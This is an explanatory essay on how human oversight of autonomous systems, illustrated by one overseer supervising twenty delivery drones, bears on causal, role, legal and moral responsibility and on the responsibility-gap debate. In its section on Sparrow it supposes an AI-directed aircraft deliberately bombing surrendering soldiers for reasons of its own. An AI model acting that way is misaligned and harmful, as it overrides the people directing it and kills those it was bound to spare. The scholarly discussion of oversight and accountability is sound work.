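# How human oversight of autonomous systems affects responsibility for their decisions

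## What human oversight is, and the kinds of responsibility it can affect

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by people who have some power over what it does. Pilots have long supervised autopilots, and plant operators supervise industrial robots. Legislators now want similar supervision of artificial intelligence (AI) that makes or prepares serious decisions. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe.

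Human oversight is appealing partly for safety and partly because it seems to provide someone who can answer for the injury when a machine that nobody is steering hurts a person. Whether the supervisor can answer for it depends on what the supervisor is able to do and on which sense of "responsible" is meant.

### One overseer and twenty drones

For example, a delivery company might use drones to fly parcels across a city. Another firm, the provider, makes the drones and their flight software. The delivery company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. Each drone plans its route, avoids obstacles, picks a spot and lowers its parcel without anyone steering it. The overseer is the person whose job is to watch the system and to approve, correct or stop what it does. She watches twenty drones on a screen in a control room some kilometres away, and she can hold any of them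 in the air, send it home or land it.

The numbers come from a real case. In February 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the drone company Matternet to fly twenty aircraft at once under a single remote pilot, as Crosby reported in *20 Drones, 1 Pilot* (2023). Matternet said the FAA did so because two years of test data had proved the arrangement safe (DroneDJ, 2023). DroneDJ also cited a model by the consultancy McKinsey in which the cost of a delivery falls to about $1.50 to $2 once one person can manage twenty drones.

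Twenty is still a high figure. Under the FAA's Part 107 rules for small drones, operators need a waiver to fly beyond the pilot's line of sight or to put one pilot in charge of several aircraft (Stack, 2026, *UAV/UAS Commercial Operations and Authorizations*). Waivers for flights beyond line of sight have historically meant one pilot per drone, according to DroneXL (2026), which also described newer approvals for one pilot and four drones. It said the regulator's central question was the pilot's workload. A general rule for flights beyond line of sight, Part 108, was still under federal review in early December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

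Researchers had looked much earlier for a limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, describe an experiment in which people redirected simulated missiles while messages interrupted them. Performance began to fall beyond sixteen missiles, close to the seventeen aircraft that studies had found air traffic controllers could manage. Other studies put the limit lower, and it generally dropped as the vehicles needed more manual control. These findings don't show that twenty delivery drones are too many, since a drone that needs nothing for most of its flight takes up little attention. But they do mean that to judge a claim that "a person was watching", we need to know how many vehicles that person was watching.

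### In, on, over and out of the loop

Engineers describe the overseer's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. People use the terms for these positions loosely, but they are clearer when applied to one decision, here a drone's descent to deliver a parcel.

| Position | What the overseer can do | When | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approve or refuse the descent | Before it starts | The drone keeps hovering |
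| On the loop | Stop or redirect the descent | While the drone is acting | The drone delivers |
| Over the loop | Set and revise the limits on all descents, such as maximum wind speed | Before and between flights | The drone delivers within the existing limits |
| Out of the loop | Nothing that affects the descent | Never | The drone delivers |

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain the difference between the first two rows in causal terms. With a human-in-the-loop, the process yields no decision unless she contributes. With a human-on-the-loop, the process runs by default, and she can prevent, change or override its result. They point out that a well-known ten-step scale of automation doesn't mark this difference, which falls between levels five and six. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six the human has a limited time to veto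 before the computer acts anyway. If the overseer is busy with another drone during that time, the level-five drone waits, while the level-six drone goes down. At level ten, the top of the scale, the computer acts without regard to the human.

People on the loop also differ in when they can intervene. An overseer watching live can act before a drone hits someone, while someone who reads the flight logs each Monday can only change later flights. Baum and Laux call the latter asynchronous oversight. They treat setting limits in advance as a third, "anticipatory" kind of corrective control, provided that the person can inspect the results and revise the limits; otherwise it is just design. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) link anticipatory control to what other researchers call the human *over* the loop, and argue that AI agents need it because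 checking every small action would defeat the purpose of delegating to them.

One person can hold several of these positions at once, because her position can differ from one decision to the next. The overseer might approve every descent, only watch the routing, and have no part in a swerve to avoid a bird, which is over before she could react. Oversight can also extend across an organisation. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the real-time layer from a systemic layer and a compliance layer. In the systemic layer, for instance, engineers look for drift in performance over many tasks. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual requirements.

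Baum and Laux reject the view that "in the loop" is the safest position for a human. They argue that a person who clicks "approve" out of habit provides no oversight, and they reserve the word "overseer" for someone whose training and circumstances have prepared them to monitor consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk. This makes oversight a form of being *on* the loop. A conscientious approver surely oversees something too, but Baum and Laux reply that such a person has two roles, one as a working part of the process and one as a check on it, and that the first can weaken the second. The dispute is partly about words, but whichever definition is used, being part of the causal chain does not guarantee that a person pays attention or exercises judgement.

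### Sheridan's five functions

The loops describe where a person stands in relation to one decision. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the whole job. In what he called supervisory control, a computer runs the process from moment to moment while a human programs it from time to time and receives information back. Chen and colleagues give his five functions in order:

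1. *Plan*: decide what the drones should do and within what limits.
2. *Teach*: turn the plan into instructions, such as routes, battery reserves and forbidden areas.
3. *Monitor*: watch whether the flights go as intended.
4. *Intervene*: correct the instructions or take over when they do not.
5. *Learn*: use the results to plan better.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) describe two loops among these functions, an inner one from intervening back to teaching and an outer one that runs through learning to the next plan. They watched 19 experienced software developers supervise AI coding agents and found that the scheme needed changes, because the developers also spent time waiting, reviewing finished work and repairing it by hand. The boundaries between functions were never entirely fixed. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short undated note, lists six functions, with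 the diagnosis of problems as a separate step.

Sheridan assumes a single supervisor, but in the drone company several people share the work. The provider's engineers and the deployer's managers do the planning and teaching, and probably most of the learning, while the overseer monitors and intervenes. Her work depends heavily on theirs because, as Chen and colleagues observe, the need for monitoring and intervention varies with the quality of the planning and instruction. If the managers draw a delivery zone carelessly, she gets a stream of alerts. According to Baum, Kiener and colleagues, monitoring is also the function that people find hardest to keep up, because attention drifts and anomalies come to look familiar. So the overseer may have the part of the job that is both most visible and least dependable. Sheridan counted "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" among the ways automation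 can alienate people from their work.

### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose drone 14 descends into a garden that its software has classified as empty, and injures a man there. Is the overseer responsible? *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of the word, adapted from a list by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The paper's test case is similar to this one, a fatal collision involving a crewless ship with a remote operator on shore.

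*Causal responsibility* means having been a cause of the event, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. Many things pass this test, including the faulty classification, the deployer's decision to serve the street, and the drone itself, which does not need a mind to be a cause.

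*Role responsibility* consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. It concerns what the overseer ought to do on her shift, before anything has gone wrong. Porter and colleagues hold that a fair assignment is clear, suits its context, is within the person's capabilities and available support, and does not conflict with her other duties. They accept that a machine can have tasks, but not moral or legal duties.

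*Legal responsibility*, or liability, is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for a past harm. In a common-law negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their injury, and that the duty covered that kind of harm. A party can also be liable without being at fault. A producer may have to pay for a defective product under strict liability, and an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence.

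People are *morally responsible* for what they did or failed to do when it is fitting to praise them, blame them or demand their reasons for it. Porter and colleagues require that the person was a cause of the event, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. For blame, they also require that the person failed in a moral duty or in the care that people owe one another. Writers on meaningful human control build on similar conditions. They want a system's behaviour to respond to human reasons and to be traceable to a person who understands it.

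Accountability overlaps with the kinds of responsibility listed above. In institutions, it means a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone entitled to ask, with possible consequences. Porter and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean deserving moral sanction. The institutional sense is worth keeping separate because people who did nothing wrong can still have this duty.

Small changes to the story pull these kinds apart:

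- The overseer follows procedure and reroutes drone 14 around a storm. A battery with a hidden defect fails on the new route, and the drone falls on the man. Her order was one of the causes, but she could not have foreseen the result and is not to blame.
- An alert about drone 14 appears for two seconds while she is landing drone 3 in an emergency. Preventing the injury was her job, so she had role responsibility. She could not in practice have done that job, and the fault lies with whoever designed it.
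- She sees the alert in good time, finishes a private message first, and the drone misses the man by a metre. She deserves blame for the lapse. With no injury, he has no negligence claim.
- She ignores the alert, the drone hits him, and her employer pays. The employer is liable even if its managers chose, trained and equipped her well.
- An inquiry calls her to explain the shift, and her records show that she acted correctly throughout. She was accountable, and she discharged that duty by answering.

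A forward-looking duty to prevent a harm does not by itself justify backward-looking blame, though people often infer one from the other. Someone whose job was to stop the harm may have been unable to, and Porter and colleagues stress that finding the person with the duty does not settle who is liable or morally to blame. Responsibility for a harm can also take forms other than blame. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue that whoever sets an AI agent's limits in advance owes an explanation for what it does, regardless of fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. On that view, the manager who drew drone 14's delivery zone might owe the injured man an explanation without deserving his resentment.

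### The two jobs of a human in the loop

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, names two functions of a human overseer. One is to spot and correct misbehaviour. For instance, a human might notice from an applicant's photograph that a credit-scoring system has the wrong age on file. The other is to be accountable, as someone who would bear the consequences of a mistake and so has an incentive to prevent it. Rahwan did not think this was enough for systems that affect whole populations. For those he proposed society-in-the-loop, in which society settles the values a system must serve and monitors compliance.

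To correct drone 14, the overseer needs a view of the garden, enough time, some idea of how the software fails, and a working stop command. To be the accountable party, she needs little more than her name on the roster. She can therefore be accountable for a mistake that she was unable to correct. The incentive that Rahwan describes then fails too, because the threat of punishment cannot make her catch a two-second alert that she had no chance to see. The threat might even weaken the incentives of the people who could have fixed the problem, if they expect only her to face the consequences. Gaube and colleagues warn of this kind of arrangement, in which people are responsible for harm they don't have the means to prevent, and everyone else has the illusion of human control.

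People harmed by an autonomous system have good reason to want a human being to answer for it. Some philosophers believe that such systems create a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no one meets the conditions for it. An organisation can appoint an overseer quickly, but giving her the control and knowledge that would make it fair to blame her takes money, design and time. When does appointing an overseer make someone responsible who ought to be, and when does it only settle in advance who will be blamed?

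## The responsibility gap: the argument that no one can be blamed

The debate about responsibility gaps began with Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argued that learning machines do some things for which no one can justly be blamed. He thought society must either face this gap or stop using the machines, and he did not consider stopping realistic.

### Matthias's argument

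Matthias starts from the way people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, often in a manual, and the operator accepts responsibility for what it does within that specification. If it does anything else, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In both cases, responsibility depends on control. Sometimes no one has control, and then no one is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the technician loses the vehicle in a hole. Society bears the loss from such accidents without blaming anyone.

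Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns from its own camera images which kinds of ground are easy to cross. It falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound, and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered after landing. Matthias adds three more familiar cases. A lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor. A program for detecting lung cancer gives a healthy person a false diagnosis. A robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child.

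His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning system causes harm through behaviour that it acquired in use, no person had enough control over that behaviour or could have foreseen it.
3. The system itself is not a fitting target of blame.
4. So no one deserves blame for the harm.

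Matthias says little about the third premise, because his subject is the human side of the relationship. Most of his paper supports the second. He goes through programming techniques in order of declining control. The programmer of a conventional system writes every line and can find and fix every error. An expert system stores knowledge as readable rules, so people can still inspect and correct it. In a neural network the knowledge is spread across numerical weights, and engineers can only infer it by feeding in test cases. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, reduces control further when the system keeps learning while in use, because mistakes are then part of the method. Matthias thinks that by this point the programmer has become a creator of "software organisms" whose behaviour depends heavily on their surroundings.

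Matthias rejects the obvious response, which is to put a person in charge of checking the machine. In a footnote on the cancer program, he calls this the trivial solution and argues that the program was meant for places with no pathologist, and that nobody would need such machines if each could have a human expert. He also thinks supervision is impossible when a machine has better information than its supervisor, or works too fast and with too many variables for a person to follow, as when software controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building.

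Matthias's argument is too hasty. He says that supervision may be impossible "in principle or for economic reasons", but the two are very different. Nobody is at fault for failing to follow a system that no human could follow, but a delivery company that finds a second overseer too expensive has made a choice, and its managers may deserve blame for it. Needing an expert supervisor also doesn't make the machine pointless, since one person can supervise many more drones than she could fly. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling lifts without a proper warning of their dangers, but he treats this as separate from fault for what a lift later does. Much of the later dispute is about whether the two are as separate as he suggests.

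The argument also depends less on learning than it first appears to. A drone whose software stays fixed after delivery doesn't learn in use, but its engineers may still be unable to predict which gardens it will misidentify. In that case, the second premise has to rest on how opaque and complicated the system is.

### Sparrow's killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. People owe at least this to their enemies, he argues, whom they would otherwise "treat like vermin", and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

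In Sparrow's main example, an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system had full information and acted for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame.

The *programmer* is to blame if the design team was negligent, but the team may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case those who sent it into battle took on the risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its designers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

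The commanding officer chose to use the weapon. Sparrow agrees that officers are responsible when artillery shells land off target, because they take that risk when they fire. But a shell does not select its target. The more a weapon selects its own targets, the less the officer's orders determine what happens, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible.

That leaves the *machine*. Sparrow argues that we can properly blame only what we could also punish, and that we can punish only a being that can suffer in a way people find morally compelling. Destroying a robot would not count as punishment unless we could feel sympathy for it, or think we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders do not control them, but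 not enough to be responsible for what they do.

So an army that uses such weapons must be unfair either to the people the weapons kill, by holding no one responsible, or to the officer, by blaming them for something they could not control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the claim that the officer is not responsible. Sparrow admits that a merely unpredictable weapon may be enough like artillery for the officer to remain responsible. The officer is cleared only if the weapon is "really choosing" its targets, and Sparrow concedes that the nature of this choosing remains somewhat mysterious. A drone that mistakes a man for a patch of lawn is much more like a stray shell than a child soldier. For such systems, Sparrow's argument does not establish a gap, and the case for one rests only on Matthias's point about foresight.

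Sparrow thinks human oversight would avoid the problem for a while, if a person had to approve every use of lethal force. But he expects armies to drop this requirement, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, enemies can jam the radio link, and countries that drop it gain an advantage over those that don't. Even if armies keep the requirement, human approval may not be enough. A fighter pilot may decide to shoot because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile, and if the computer was wrong, it is unclear how much of the decision was the pilot's.

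### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, grants that responsibility requires control but denies that commanders lack it. Under his fairly demanding test, a person controls an outcome if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and would not occur if they didn't.

A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound clearly controls whether that compound is bombed. The case is harder when the commander orders the weapon to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, with no further contact. This commander does not control whether the weapon bombs a given target, because on a similar patrol it might have picked another target or none. But Himmelreich points out that the commander does control whether the weapon goes out, and therefore whether anything is at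 risk of being bombed. He calls this risk a probabilistic outcome.

Himmelreich uses two examples to argue that control over a risk can be enough for responsibility. In the first, a killer operates a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer has no control over which of them dies, but nobody would accept this as an excuse. Since the killer also has bad intentions, the second example involves the head of a mountain rescue team, who sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the danger, and the climber and one ranger die. The head of the team must answer for the decision to take that risk, even if it was the right decision and deserves no blame.

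The same reasoning applies to the delivery company. Its managers control whether one person supervises twenty drones above people's gardens, and so they control a risk that somebody will get hurt, even though they do not control whether drone 14 injures this particular man. The overseer, by contrast, did not choose the number of drones or the delivery zone, and in the case of the two-second alert, no order she could realistically have given would have prevented the injury. Under Himmelreich's argument, responsibility therefore falls on the people who deployed the system before it falls on anyone in the control room.

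Matthias had already accepted that people can predict a learning system statistically, but said that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out errors, and so does not help to establish responsibility. That seems wrong about recklessness, because a driver who overtakes on a blind bend knows only the odds and still deserves blame for taking the risk. But it seems right about people who were careful. If managers tested the drones thoroughly, had good reason to think the risk small, and were unlucky, then on Himmelreich's argument they are answerable but not blameworthy. A gap in blame remains in such cases, though it is much less alarming than the one Matthias described.

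Other critics reject the first premise. Himmelreich describes three groups of them. Believers in moral luck think that people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. Others hold that people are responsible for what reflects their judgements and attitudes, whether or not they controlled it. Still others trace responsibility back to an earlier act. A drunk driver, for example, may have had no control at the moment of the crash but did control the drinking. Tracing suits autonomous systems well, since the important choices usually come early, but it too leaves no one to blame if all the earlier choices were reasonable.

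Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest another way to close the gap, in which a person of high enough standing accepts "blank check" responsibility for what military robots do. This would at least establish who must answer for the robots' actions, but it is doubtful that accepting responsibility makes the person deserve blame. Much depends on the person's standing, because a general who volunteers could have refused, while an overseer who accepts the same terms as part of her job may have had little choice.

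Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military's existing chain of command can settle who is responsible for autonomous weapons. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) thinks the main ethical danger is that commanders will use AI as "a pretext for surrendering their own responsibility for judgment". If Filler is right, belief in the gap could itself do harm by giving commanders an excuse that many of them do not deserve.

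### Whether a gap would matter

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the gap exists. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's argument as a dilemma. Either we can trace responsibility for the harm to a human being, in which case there is no gap, or we cannot, in which case nobody is a fitting target of blame and it is a mistake to demand one, as it would be after a landslide.

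The second half of this dilemma is harder to accept than the first because, unlike a landslide, the drone flight was arranged by people, for profit, over someone else's garden. Himmelreich's definition of a gap reflects this difference. He says a gap exists when a system that can act, but is not a moral agent, does something for which no one is responsible, although a human who did the same thing would have been. Tigard may still be right that the injured man's anger has no proper target, but the man may have lost something as a result.

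Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that some kinds of responsibility might suit some machines. Danaher reports a related proposal by Christian List, who compares certain AI systems with organised groups that can bear responsibility collectively. This would undermine the third premise, but it is hard to see how it would help the man in the garden, because a drone, unlike a company, has no money or reputation to lose unless people first decide to give it some.

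Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, complains that few writers on the responsibility gap explain why it is serious, and he cites Königs and Danaher as philosophers who think it may not be a problem at all. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, do give reasons. People who can always offer a good excuse have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People who have suffered a wrong may also find no one to resent, which can leave them feeling helpless and cynical about morality.

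These reasons are not equally strong. Compensation does not require blame, since liability can arise without fault. The point about incentives is stronger, but it concerns people who could have been more careful, and who can usually be blamed for not having been. The third reason resembles Danaher's 2016 argument about a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish a wrongdoer but there is none to punish. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take from him the further worry that people may then look for a scapegoat. Because an overseer is easy to find, this is probably the most important consequence of a gap for her.

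Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, hold that a gap in blame can be acceptable. Society tolerates that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They would likewise accept autonomous systems if the systems reduce the overall risk, the risk to each person is as small as possible, and the tolerated rate of failure is as low as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but object that this argument assumes an answer to the hard question of which precautions are reasonable for a system that nobody can fully predict. They also fear that engineers would end up setting their own standard. The objection is fair, but it seems to be a reason to let others set the standard rather than to insist on a culprit after every accident.

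In his 2022 paper Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. He starts from tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something of moral importance. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose well and still feel that she has failed the other. People cope by pretending that nothing was lost, by passing the decision to someone else, or by taking responsibility and living with it. Each response has drawbacks. Delegation usually moves the burden to another person, as when social media companies pay moderators to look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. Delegating to a machine might reduce that burden, because a machine has no conscience. But we only get this benefit if we don't then look for a human to blame.

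The argument covers fewer cases than it might seem to, and Danaher claims only that gaps are sometimes good. Suppose that a drone loses power and can reach only two gardens, with a person in each. It might be kinder to let the software choose than to give the overseer one second to decide who gets hurt. Drone 14, however, could have hovered, and nobody had to be hurt to protect anything of value. Even in the two-garden case, the person who wrote the rule that the software follows had months to think about it.

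### Kiener and the abundance of responsibility

Kiener thinks that after an accident with AI, too many people are responsible rather than too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. People are answerable when others can properly demand that they give reasons for what they did. Matthias mentioned both answerability and blame but required control for each, whereas Kiener separates the two.

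He builds on an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame. Yet if he shrugged and called it bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would do the parents a further wrong. Kiener concludes that the driver owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control. He calls this *strict moral answerability*, "strict" because it does not depend on fault. It is enough for it that a person

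- caused the harm or contributed to it, and
- had an obligation beforehand to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener supports this by adapting an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I fail to do what I had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. The driver had reason to protect pedestrians, and once he has failed, the next best thing includes answering to the family. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, argues that the same driver is not answerable, because people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement and the accident did not reflect the driver's.

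In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has written software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. If he is right, the testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants may all be answerable as well. It would then be impractical to demand answers from everyone, but arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few.

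An overseer may be the arbitrary choice that Kiener warns against, even though appointing one looks like a practical solution to this dilemma. He suggests that a person who *takes* responsibility gives others permission to hold them answerable, which removes the injustice. That works for someone who volunteers freely, such as the head of the drone company, but much less well for an employee the company nominates.

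Kiener's first condition is also hard to apply to supervisors. A human-in-the-loop who approves a descent has plainly contributed to what follows, but a human-on-the-loop who watches and does nothing has contributed only by omission, and Kiener sets aside the puzzles about omissions. It would be strange if the person whose job was to stop the harm owed the injured man less of an answer than the mechanic who fitted the battery. So the condition probably has to cover some failures to act, which would make the abundance of responsibility even greater.

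This does not refute Matthias on blame, because the careful engineers and owners Kiener describes are blameless, as Matthias said. Kiener replies that once people have a fair and workable practice of answering to one another, it is unclear why they would still need blame, except where the answers reveal a fault. That exception is important. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) describes a view on which the quality of a person's answer determines whether they deserve blame. On such a view, an inquiry can begin without a suspect, which seems better than beginning by asking who was on shift. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue that whoever sets an AI agent's limits owes an explanation, which also gives some idea of whom to ask first.

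### Four gaps, and what an overseer could do about each

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias and Sparrow described only one of four responsibility gaps. The other three can exist even where no one deserves blame, and an overseer would need something different to close each one.

The *culpability gap* is the one Matthias had in mind. Because AI systems make prediction and control harder, people have new and legitimate excuses. In a hypothetical case, the provider updates the drones' software overnight with data from another city, the deployer has a new delivery zone, and only the two together lead drone 14 to mistake a man under a green blanket for grass. Each firm acted reasonably, and nobody foresaw the combination. An overseer would close this gap only if she knew the software could make such mistakes, had a real chance to stop the descent, and failed through her own fault. If she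 does everything right and the drone still hits the man, nobody is to blame. Good oversight can reduce the number of such injuries, but it can't guarantee that someone is to blame for those that remain.

People also owe each other explanations in everyday life, often when blame is not at issue, and the *moral accountability gap* arises when a system leaves them unable to give one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because it came from an opaque program. In the drone company, the injured man might ask the overseer why she let the drone come down, and she might be able to tell him only that the screen showed green. To explain further, she would need to understand the system well enough to say what the green light was based on, why she relied on it, and what it could have missed. She would also need her employer's permission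 to talk to him. Kiener would accept a much shorter answer, because he doesn't think answering requires a detailed account of what happened. A sincere acknowledgement has value, but someone who wants to know *why* could reasonably find it inadequate.

Officials are accountable in the more formal, institutional sense to bodies such as parliaments and courts. The *public accountability gap* appears when the real decisions move to programmers and data analysts, often in private firms, whose work those bodies cannot easily examine. Suppose a city hires the drone company to carry defibrillators to people with heart attacks, and the software repeatedly sends them late to one poor district. When councillors ask why, the city's officials do not know how the software ranks the calls, and the company says this is a trade secret. An overseer in the company's control room cannot close this gap, however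 attentive she is. Closing it would require a public official who has access to the ranking rules and flight records, the competence to understand them, and a duty to appear before the council.

The *active responsibility gap* concerns the future and does not require an accident. It exists when the people who design, run or use a system do not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it. A manager at the provider may believe her job is to shorten delivery times and the people in the gardens are someone else's concern. Or an overseer may notice that drones come too close to people every week, but work under a bonus scheme that rewards completed deliveries. To help close the gap, the overseer would have to look for such patterns, report them to someone who must respond, and be able to ground the drones without losing pay. She cannot do the manager's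 part, and appointing her widens the gap if it convinces the manager that safety is now the control room's job.

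## When an overseer is responsible: control, knowledge and the power to intervene

Oversight looks like a direct answer to the responsibility gap. If the trouble with an autonomous system is that no person controls what it does, an organisation can put a person in control of it. The reasoning behind this runs roughly as follows:

1. A gap opens only if nobody had enough control over a harm, or knew enough about it, to be responsible for it.
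2. An overseer can stop what the system does.
3. An overseer knows, or can find out, when to stop it.
4. So if a system with an overseer causes harm, somebody did have enough control and knowledge, and there is no gap.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but appointing an overseer does not give her the power and knowledge that the premises assume. An overseer who has enough of both and uses them well is not to blame even if somebody gets hurt, so the argument shows at most that there is a person whose conduct is worth examining.

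### Taking the conditions away one at a time

What would make the claims about her true? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective at reducing risk:

- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
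- *Self-control*: she can decide on any of the courses of action open to her, and carry it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: she means to reduce risks, while giving due weight to the interests of users and others.

Some researchers argue that an overseer is morally responsible if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On their account, an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and also has fitting intentions.

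Suppose she starts with all four. Drone 14 starts descending towards a man lying under a green blanket, which the software has classified as grass. An alert shows her a camera picture and gives her ten seconds to respond. The hold button works, she is rested, and she wants to keep people safe. If she ignores the alert, she is responsible for what happens and would need a very good excuse to avoid blame.

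The overseer has no causal power if the hold button still lights up when she presses it but the drones stopped responding to it after the last software update. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, a control that only seems to influence the system. She is then no more responsible for the descent than a neighbour watching from a window, though she may be responsible for what she could still do, such as calling an ambulance. Whoever shipped the update or failed to test the button bears more responsibility. If the button works but grounds the whole fleet for an hour, it is an unattractive option rather than a pseudo-option. She then has causal power, and the disruption is at best part of her excuse.

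If the button works but the screen shows only a green light and no picture, she lacks epistemic access. She can stop the descent, but she has no more reason to stop this one than any other, and stopping them all would close the business. Sterz and colleagues require sufficient rather than perfect knowledge, and how much is sufficient depends on what she is there to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the software fails or reaches the limits of its competence, catching its errors, and working with it to do better than either would alone. The third also requires her to know when not to intervene. An overseer who knows enough to take over a drone that has signalled a fault may know far too little to notice when a drone has misread a garden and signalled nothing.

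An overseer can lose self-control without anyone noticing. Sterz and colleagues describe a case much like hers, in which watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person cannot help losing concentration. The alert appears and the button works, but she takes eleven seconds to react because nothing has happened for six hours. If almost anyone in her seat would have drifted off, the people who designed the shift bear more of the responsibility than she does. Self-control is probably the hardest condition to judge afterwards, because a person who could not help drifting off looks much like one who was careless.

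In the final case, she lacks only fitting intentions. She sees the man, knows that she can stop the drone, and lets it descend because she earns a bonus for completed deliveries. She is fully responsible and plainly to blame. Trying to hold her accountable can lead to a milder version of this problem. Sterz and colleagues suggest that if she has to file a report after every override, she may let a doubtful output stand for fear that she could not explain overriding it.

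An overseer who lacks only fitting intentions fails to protect the man, but can fairly be blamed. If she lacks causal power, knowledge or self-control, she can't protect him either, and people could only blame her unfairly. If Sterz and colleagues are right that nobody can be an effective overseer without being morally responsible, then whatever would let her protect the man would also make it fair to blame her. A company cannot honestly say that its oversight was effective and also that nobody could have expected the overseer to prevent the accident.

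This link holds partly by definition, and the definition leaves some questions open. Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness comes in degrees, but they do not say how effective oversight must be in a given situation. A strict reading of their conditions would also excuse an overseer who came to work drunk, or who closed the camera window to watch a film, because she lacked self-control or knowledge by the time of the alert. The usual remedy is to trace her responsibility back to the earlier choice. Responsibility can be traced to other people in the same way, because several people can meet the conditions at once. If the deployer's managers knew that blankets confused the software and could have suspended deliveries, they are also responsible, regardless of what she did.

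### Meaningful human control

The four conditions concern one person, whereas meaningful human control concerns the whole arrangement of people and machines, so it can attribute control to someone who has never been near the control room. Campaigners and diplomats first used the phrase when discussing autonomous weapons. They meant that humans rather than computers should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), the phrase won wide agreement before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant, and they set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

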